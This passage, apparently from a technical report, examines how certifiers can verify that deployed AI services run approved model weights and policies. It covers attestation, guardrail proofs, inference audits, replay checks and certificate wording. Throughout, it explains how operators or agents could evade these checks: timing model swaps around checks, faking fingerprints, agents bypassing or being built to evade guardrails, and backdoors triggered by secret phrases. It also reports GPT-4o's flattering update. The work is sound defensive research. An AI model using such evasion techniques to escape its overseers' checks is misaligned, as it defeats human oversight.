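Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the operating system and the hypervisor are trustworthy, because otherwise an attacker could keep a genuine copy of the model just for the checks and run a different model. The hypervisor monitors the model's memory and blocks it if anything changes. On a company's own servers, a certifier could make the same assumption only about a locked image whose code it had reviewed.

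A watermark is also weaker evidence than a hash, because it shows only that the sampled layers still produce the right signature. An edit that leaves those bits intact would pass. In the tests, retraining four layers destroyed their watermarks, but a certifier would want to know how small an edit the check can detect. The certifier would also have to examine and approve the watermarked weights, since they differ slightly from the originals.

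Counting tokens would still be useful on a server, where it can be combined with hashes instead of watermarks. A busy replica would be checked more often than an idle one, and an operator who served many customers with an unapproved model would trigger some checks.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence with every response

A *guardrail* is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. Users of a chatbot have to trust its developer's claim that one is in place. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developers to prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran when the system produced a response.

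The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program inside a TEE. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through this program. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up, and the developer then loads the agent, whose prompts and other details can stay secret. For each request $x$ and response $r$, the wrapper obtains signed evidence containing its own measurement $m$ and the value

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r).$$

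The user compares $m$ with the hash of the published program and $d$ with the hash of the conversation. If both match, the measured wrapper handled this request and returned this response.

The measurement $m$ still dates from start-up, so it wouldn't reveal a later change to the wrapper in memory. The hash $d$ is new each time and gives the user a link between the measured program and one particular reply. Periodic attestation doesn't provide this link.

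Jin, Duan and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Creating the evidence took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took five. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run inside the TEE. The system needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. Verification correctly failed in all ten trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with altered evidence and all 100 with altered responses.

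These attacks were simple, and the evidence omits much that a certifier cares about. The agent and the guardrails called language models over the internet, so no measurement covered those models' weights. The agent itself is also unmeasured, and if it can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The designers suggest letting developers add only prompts, which can't execute anything.

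A guardrail that runs correctly can still make mistakes. In their tests, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and write an agent that evades it. They therefore warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

In the example deployment, the filters and the model both run on machines that the certifier can measure, so similar evidence could cover both. Each replica could sign a hash of the request, the reply and the current register value. A customer with a complaint could then prove which policy version was on record when the replica answered, even if the company had since changed the policy.

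### AFTUNE: auditing a computation afterwards

The weight checks discussed so far can detect an unapproved model only while it is running. An auditor can avoid this limit by making the server commit to each computation as it happens, then choosing later which ones to check. Restoring the approved model afterward doesn't change the evidence, because the server has already given the client hashes of what it computed.

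Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use this approach in a system called AFTUNE. The model runs on ordinary GPUs outside any TEE. An audit of a reply works as follows:

1. The company publishes a hash of the approved weights in advance.
2. When it answers a request, its server divides the model's layers into blocks, hashes the intermediate values that pass from one block to the next, and sends these hashes to the client. It stores the values themselves.
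3. The client later picks a block at random.
4. A TEE loads that block's weights and the stored values, checks them against the hashes, and repeats the calculation. If the result differs by more than a small tolerance, the audit fails.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the hashes form a chain from the client's request to the reply. A company that used different weights in one block would have to supply either weights that don't match the published hash or an output that doesn't follow from the approved weights. The client would detect either mismatch if it picked that block to check.

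For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording the hashes slowed inference by 4% to 15%, and each request needed about 1 to 4 MB of storage. Checking a request took 6 to 27 seconds. The client can check only some of the blocks. If a company falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checked ten, the client would have about a 65% chance of detecting the fraud. Replacing the whole model affects every block, so checking one block is enough to detect it.

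Auditing random requests gives a much better chance of sampling a ten-minute model swap than hourly random checks of the machine, which had a 15% chance. Suppose replica 5 answers one request per second and the client or certifier audits a random 1% of requests. The chance that the auditor picks at least one of the 600 requests served during the swap is $1 - 0.99^{600}$, or about 99.8%. If an engineer changes the model for only one request, however, the chance that it is audited is only 1%.

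The company must not be able to predict which requests the auditor will check, or it could use the approved model only for those. Jin, Zhang and colleagues prefer to start auditing only after the company has submitted all its hashes, because activity in the TEE could reveal the auditor's habits. A service that runs continuously never finishes submitting hashes, so the auditor should choose requests uniformly at random or change its strategy often.

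Rounding also complicates the check, because different processors round numbers differently and an honest recalculation doesn't match exactly. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, these differences were so large that an attacker could hide a manipulation of the model's intermediate values among them. With the 32-bit format float32, they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. The designers therefore treat float32 as the minimum for checking inference, although they note that an attacker would rarely have time to compute a suitable manipulation before the reply is due. Replica 5 stores each weight in two bytes, and calculating in float32 would make it slower or require more memory.

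### Replaying sampled replies

A verifier with its own copy of the model can check replies without any record of the intermediate values. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to catch an intruder who steals a model by hiding pieces of its weights in ordinary-looking replies. The same method can also reveal that replies came from a different model.

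A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output depends entirely on a starting value called the seed. A second run with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, although rounding differences occasionally change one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is given such differences, and flag a reply if it contains tokens that are too unlikely.

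Replaying a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the full reply and can process all its tokens in parallel, whereas the server has to produce them one at a time. The verifier's throughput is typically three to ten times higher.

On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the information that replies could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of cases. Parallel work by Karvonen and others is more relevant to certification. Their version of the test distinguished a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A hash of the weights file can miss this compression.

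The seed is essential to this test. Some other methods, such as TOPLOC, compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the approved model over it, and submit the matching fingerprints. This takes less compute than honest generation because the approved model only has to read the text. AFTUNE may be open to the same trick when the software picks tokens at random, since its inference audit repeats the model's calculations but doesn't check those picks. Replaying with a known seed prevents the trick, as long as the operator can't choose the seed after seeing the reply.

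Statistical tests compare many replies from the service with many from a reference model, without needing a seed or access to the server. They can reveal a general difference but can't verify an individual reply.

In the example deployment, the certifier could keep the approved weights and policy bundle on its own machine and use them to replay a random sample of replies. If the engineer had edited the system prompt on Wednesday, a replay with the approved prompt would probably flag Wednesday's replies, because a different prompt changes the token probabilities.

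To replay customers' requests, the certifier would have to see their conversations, which many customers would refuse to allow. It could instead run the verifier inside a TEE that releases only a pass or fail, or send its own test requests. The tests would have to look like customers' requests, because an operator who recognised them could answer them with the approved model. Replays also miss changes that don't affect the sampled replies, such as a hidden behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

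### Checking eight replicas at the same moment

Eight valid results don't show that all eight replicas were running the approved model at the same time. Suppose the verifier checks them in order, five minutes apart, and the company knows the schedule. It could load the approved model on each replica shortly before that replica's turn and run a cheaper one on the other seven. Every replica would pass, but most customers would get the cheaper model.

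*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (Frolikov, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for networks of small devices such as factory sensors. It distinguishes the gap between two checks of one device from the gap between checks of different devices. In the paper's example, device A passes its check and is then infected by malware. Device B passes after that because its request arrived late, and the verifier wrongly concludes that both devices are now clean.

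Their system, TRAIN, makes all the devices measure themselves at an agreed moment. If the devices have synchronised clocks, the verifier simply includes the time in its request. Devices without clocks use their position in the network instead. Each device passes the request on, and then waits for

$$(H - h)\,(t_{\text{request}} + t_{\text{hash}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps to the farthest device, $h$ is the device's own number of steps from the verifier, $t_{\text{request}}$ is the time the request needs for one step, and $t_{\text{hash}}$ is the time a device needs to check it. Devices near the verifier wait longest, so all of them start at about the same moment.

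Frolikov and colleagues calculate that, for a chain of 10,000 steps at one millisecond each, this reduces the spread from 10,000 milliseconds to one. The remaining millisecond comes from inaccuracies in the devices' timers. The calculation assumes that every step takes equally long, which is only approximately true in real networks. Frolikov and colleagues built a prototype with three devices and simulated networks of up to a million.

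TRAIN closes only the gap between devices. To cover the time between two checks of the same device, it relies on either RATA or a related design called CASU, which blocks every change to program memory except an authorised update. Protected hardware also ensures that each device receives the request and starts on time, even if malware controls the rest of the device.

A certifier can measure all the replicas at the same time, as TRAIN does, but should not openly announce the time in advance. TRAIN can announce it because RATA would record a last-minute restoration and CASU would have prevented the change. A GPU server has no such protection for its weights, so an announcement would give the company time to restore the original weights on all eight replicas. In a single data centre, the verifier can send eight nonces at once, without warning, and demand replies within five seconds. It could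 also send the time in advance, encrypted so that only the measured code in each replica can read it. The replicas should check random blocks of the weights, since hashing all of them would slow the entire service for 70 seconds.

Independent checks can be more likely than simultaneous ones to catch a brief violation. If all eight replicas run an unapproved filter for ten minutes, joint checks averaging one an hour have a 15% chance of falling within that period. Eight independent random schedules, each averaging one check an hour, have a 74% chance of including at least one check in that period, with the same total number of measurements. Unpredictable timing also makes it hard for the company to switch each replica to the approved filter just for its check, because the company doesn't know which replica will be checked next. A certifier could use independent random checks for everyday monitoring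 and add an occasional joint check when it needs evidence about all eight replicas at one moment.

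## Writing a certificate that the evidence supports

The certifier has evidence from each replica's start, a log of later changes, hourly attestation results and perhaps some replayed replies. It wanted to tell the public that the service is now running the approved weights under the approved policies. The evidence doesn't support that claim, because all of it concerns particular machines at past times.

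The certifier can make three narrower statements. A *start statement* covers the state a machine started in, an *interval statement* covers a period of operation, and an *output statement* covers a single reply.

The wording below assumes that the example deployment uses a locked image. The only permitted change is a new policy bundle signed by the certifier, which the loader records in the register. The gateway runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and clients check at every request whether the attestation results have expired.

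### The start statement

> By 09:12 on Monday, replica 5 had started from image A and loaded weights W and policy bundle 12. We built image A from source code that we had reviewed. We assume that the manufacturers' signing keys were secret and that nobody had physically tampered with the machine. We make no claim about any later time.

The evidence is a signed report in which every item on the measurement list matches its reference value. If the nonce was sent at 09:11 and answered at 09:12, the certificate can state that the replica had finished loading by 09:12, but not when it started.

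This statement is about a past event, so it has no exposure window and doesn't expire. But it can still turn out to be wrong. If AMD discovers in December that somebody stole a signing key before that Monday, the certifier has to withdraw every start statement that relied on the key.

### The interval statement

> From 09:12 on Monday to 14:00 on Thursday, replica 5 ran without a restart, used only weights W, and applied only policy bundles 12 and 13, both of which we had approved. We assume that nobody exploited a flaw in the approved software to alter the replica's memory. After 14:00, clients may accept a replica with a recorded but unapproved change for up to 60 minutes. An unrecorded change could last until the next restart.

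This needs a start statement and three other pieces of evidence. First, the certifier's review of the image must show that every ordinary way of changing the weights or policies is either blocked or recorded. Second, the log must match the register and contain only approved entries. Third, there must be evidence that the replica has not restarted, since a restart clears the register. The certifier can confirm this from the replica's signing key if the replica generates the key at start-up and never saves it, because finding the same key in Monday's and Thursday's results then means the replica ran without interruption between them.

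The log is cumulative, so a missed hourly check doesn't leave part of the interval uncovered. Without such a log, a short swap could fall between two checks, so the certifier couldn't write "throughout" and could make only a weaker claim, such as "replica 5 passed 77 checks".

The 60-minute figure applies to changes on the replica. If the certifier withdraws approval, the figure is 75 minutes. The certificate should give both. A certificate for the whole service also has to list the gateway and all eight replicas separately. If replica 7 restarted on Tuesday night, it has two intervals with a gap between them.

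### The output statement

> At 14:55 on Thursday, replica 5 produced the reply with hash H2 from the request with hash H1, using weights W and policy bundle 13. We assume that the replica's signing key never left its virtual machine and that the approved software was still in control.

Here the replica signs a record that links the request, the reply and the versions in use. Bicakci proposes such a record, called an attested evaluation bundle, for grant applications. It includes separate hashes of the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text, everything the model received (including the system prompt and scoring rubric), and the output. An outside time-stamping authority supplies the time. The agency then adds the record to a log in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration.

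The multiple input hashes address what Bicakci calls input silencing, in which somebody removes part of a submission before the model reads it. This could happen in the example deployment if the gateway shortened a customer's request. A record containing only what replica 5 received would still look correct, so the gateway also has to sign a hash of what the customer sent.

In Bicakci's design, the machine measures the model and the rubric at launch and copies that measurement into each record. An output statement therefore depends on an interval statement that covers the time up to the reply. When the machine sends Thursday's 14:55 reply, the latest hardware-signed evidence is from 14:00. The 15:00 report covers the hour since then, so the certifier can confirm the reply a few minutes after the customer reads it.

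Recalculating or replaying a reply, as described in the previous section, supports an output statement more directly because it tests the reply itself, but it covers only the replies that somebody checks.

### Linking a benchmark result to later replies

A customer usually cares less about hash W than about what the certifier found when it tested the model. No vendor in Ansari's sample cryptographically signs its evaluation results, so customers have to trust the developer's own report. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to carry a test result from the audit to later replies. It has three stages, each in a TEE:

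1. *Preparation (optional).* The developer sends an encrypted model. The TEE compresses it to lower precision, hashes both versions and publishes a signed link between the two hashes.
2. *Audit.* The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and test data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the score in a public log, together with evidence that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
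3. *Use.* A new TEE downloads that evidence and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model again, and the TEE shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. It then answers the user's prompt and signs the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score together.

The model stays secret from the auditor, and the test data from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on it. A user who gets a harmful reply can prove to a regulator that the reply came from a model with a passing score.

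The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per parameter, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
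| Four processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but in its own figures that ratio is for processor cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. The enclave reduced speed by only 10%, so most of the extra cost comes from working without a GPU and renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but they haven't built one.

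The design limits changes after the measurement by keeping machines short-lived. Every session gets a new enclave with empty memory, which loads and hashes the model and shuts down when the session ends. An engineer would have only that session to alter the model. Copying the small model into the enclave took up to two minutes. Replica 5 needs ten minutes to start, so the company couldn't restart it for every customer, and keeping it running for days would again require an interval statement.

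The published protocols have other gaps between their stages. They leave out replay protection and key rotation, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system needs. The audit pseudocode also puts only the hashes of the model and the test into the signed evidence. It publishes the score separately, although the text describes the score as part of the link. Anyone implementing the audit should sign the score too, because otherwise a developer could attach a better one.

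The audit score also has no expiry date. A model's hash will still match next year even if the auditor has since found a serious mistake in the test, so users need a way to learn that the auditor has withdrawn the result.

A developer may also audit the compressed model, serve the full one, and present the audit as a valid approximation. In the prototype's tests, the two versions' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of other settings. A certifier who defines "approved" as byte-for-byte identical can't accept that substitution.

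Each benchmark ran with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to act as a professional summariser. The signed reply identifies the model and the user's prompt but no policy bundle. A certifier for the example deployment would have to run the tests with the company's real system prompt and filters, and include the bundle's hash in both the audit evidence and the replies.

### Why a model name isn't enough

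A certificate that identifies a service by its public name can stop applying to the model behind that name without anyone noticing. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives two examples. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version fixed the problem. An output statement would have identified the version that produced them.

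They define the problem formally. An identifier $i$, such as a model name, leads to a configuration $r(i;c)$ that may depend on the context $c$, meaning the time, the user or the region. The identifier is *stable* over a set of contexts $C$ if

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $s$ is a single configuration. A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier is stable wherever people intend to use the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can tell which system that was.

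Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether existing identifiers meet this standard by examining system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returned with replies and described as identifying the configuration behind them. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account and collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names. Four of the names contained a date and were supposed to refer to fixed versions. The least variable of these four returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most variable name returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name.

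These figures rule out the field as a reference for a certificate, but they don't show that the weights changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers, and different hardware or updated serving software might alter it. Under the paper's definition, an identifier is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the fingerprints can't distinguish new weights from a new server. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

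The proposed remedies are attestation, for regulators' decisions, and *behavioural fingerprinting*, in which an outsider regularly sends test prompts and looks for changes in the replies. Fingerprinting needs no cooperation from the provider, but the tester should keep some prompts secret, since a provider who knows them all could tune a changed model to pass.

Ristea and Mavroudis overstate what attestation can show. They write that the provider commits to the weights and configuration when the TEE starts, and that any later change to the served configuration produces a different report. This is true of changes that require a restart, but replica 5 kept producing the same digests after Wednesday's edit to the system prompt. Their argument supports a statement about the deployment at startup. It supports a statement about an interval only if the software blocks or records later changes. They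 also assume that the provider sets up the TEE correctly and operates it honestly, so their conclusion applies to a dishonest operator only if the certifier has reviewed the image.

### How soon operators could supply the evidence

Ansari's taxonomy rates TEE attestation of inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but would take two to three years to integrate or scale up. It rates certificates for individual outputs as requiring research, with a horizon of five to ten years. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

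The near-term rating fits the start statement best, because Ansari defines the mechanism as attesting the TEE's initial state. Ansari adds that a verifier can use it to confirm which model produced a given output, but that claim belongs in the output statement, which needs a signature on each reply. None of the twenty mechanisms records changes to weights and policies, so the taxonomy has no rating for the interval statement.

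An estimate of five to ten years seems cautious for output statements in a service like the example deployment. Schnabl and colleagues have already signed individual replies, though slowly, and the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype took about a tenth of a second to sign one. Neither project has demonstrated this for a large model on confidential GPUs, with a log of policy changes, at the scale of a commercial service.

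### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The example deployment would need one only if the company sold it for such a use. For most of the listed uses, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the provider do the assessment itself. A certificate from an outside body can last up to four years, or five for systems covered by existing product-safety laws. A four-year certificate lasts about 35,000 times as long as replica 5's attestation result.

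A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider described in advance don't count.

Comparing hashes doesn't show whether a modification is substantial. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash of the policy bundle but probably not the system's compliance. A search tool that starts returning different material could affect compliance while every hash stays the same. The certifier of a system that keeps learning can't list the approved hashes in advance. An assessor can at least use attestation to learn that something changed and when, so that a person can judge whether it matters.

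The Act doesn't require proof that the running version is the assessed one. Providers must document software versions, sign a declaration of conformity and tell any outside body involved about planned changes that could affect compliance. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs that help to identify substantial modifications, but the Act doesn't require logs that the operator can't alter. It therefore relies on the provider to declare changes, and Ristea and Mavroudis criticise it for treating an audit as informative until somebody declares a change. With a register and an interval statement, the assessor could check the declaration.

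Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. To establish which version ran between visits, the auditor has to examine records from the whole year, but an operator who keeps only ordinary logs could edit them before the auditor arrives. If the operator instead had its replicas' registers signed every hour and sent to an outside verifier, the auditor could compare the versions in use on any day with the versions it had tested.

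### Five threats to the three statements

The table assumes the locked image, the gateway and the client checks described above. "Outside intruder" means someone who has already gained control of a running replica. That row also covers an engineer at the company who gains control by exploiting a flaw. An operator who opens up its own servers belongs in the last row.

| Threat | Start statement | Interval statement | Output statement |
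|---|---|---|---|
| Careless update | Supported: a wrong file fails the loader's check, and the replica doesn't start | Supported with conditions: the image must block or record every way of changing a setting | Supported with conditions: the signed record must include the policy version and the gateway's rules |
| Outside intruder | Supported: the verifier already has evidence from before the break-in | Unsupported: the intruder can alter memory without leaving an entry in the log | Unsupported: the intruder can make the replica sign false records |
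| Dishonest cloud host | Supported with conditions: the firmware must be patched, and the loader must hash the copy it passes on | Supported with conditions: the hardware's memory protection must hold for the whole interval | Supported with conditions: the client must check that the signing key belongs to the attested replica |
| Dishonest operator | Supported with conditions: the certifier must review and build the image and keep the reference values | Supported with conditions: the image must have no login or model-swapping function, and the verifier must account for every restart | Supported with conditions: the key must originate in the TEE and stay there, or the operator can relay evidence as in CVE-2026-33697 |
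| Physical attacker | Unsupported: a stolen hardware key can sign a false report | Unsupported: the attacker can forge later reports too | Unsupported: the attacker can certify a signing key of its own |

The certifier can confirm some conditions more easily than others. It can read the source code, build the image and keep the reference values itself, and be fairly confident in the results. It can't confirm that the approved software has no exploitable flaw or that nobody at the data centre has opened a server. Physical tampering is a greater concern when the operator owns the building. The certifier could then require the operator to rent machines from an independent cloud provider, so that tampering would at least require two companies to collude.

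The cloud-host row would be worse for the prototype of Attestable Audits than it is in the table. Amazon both designs the Nitro hardware and operates the cloud, so the manufacturer and host are not separate, as they usually are. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose whom to trust. The developer would then send its secret model to all of those systems, and a flaw in any of them could expose it.

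Replaying sampled replies gives some protection in the cells marked "unsupported" for output statements, because the certifier replays them on a separate machine. An intruder can forge a signature on replica 5 but can't easily make a different model's reply match the approved model's. The certificate should report the replay results separately, as the share of replies checked and the number that failed.

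### What lies outside all three statements

Even if nothing changed after a measurement, the certificate wouldn't show that the approved weights are safe, because they might contain a hidden behaviour that no test triggered. An attested benchmark score proves that somebody ran the test and got that result, but evaluation researchers would have to determine whether the test predicts harm in real use.

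The statements also don't establish that anyone can control an AI agent. In their September 2026 draft, Sardar and colleagues warn against equating evidence about an agent's technical state with what they call governability, which also depends on whether the agent's identity and permissions suit the task, whether someone is responsible for its actions, and whether people can still intervene. Suppose replica 5 runs approved weights under an approved policy that allows payments. All three statements could be true while it sends money to the wrong supplier and no employee can stop the transfer. A certifier could test some of this, such as by ordering a shutdown and timing it, but that would be a separate examination with its own evidence.

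The certificate also doesn't show that all of the company's traffic goes to attested servers. Attestation identifies the eight participating replicas but can't reveal an unattested ninth server. A client that runs the checks will refuse the ninth server, but the company could use that server for every customer whose software doesn't run them. The certifier should therefore limit the certificate to connections on which the client has verified the evidence.

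The certifier could also look for missing traffic in the company's accounts. All four vendors in Ansari's sample already report token counts for each request. If the replicas added those counts to their signed records, the certifier could compare the monthly total with what the company billed. If the company billed for ten billion tokens but the signed records covered only nine billion, about a tenth of the service would have run somewhere else. The company could still hide the difference by leaving customers out of the accounts it shows the certifier, so this check also needs a financial auditor.
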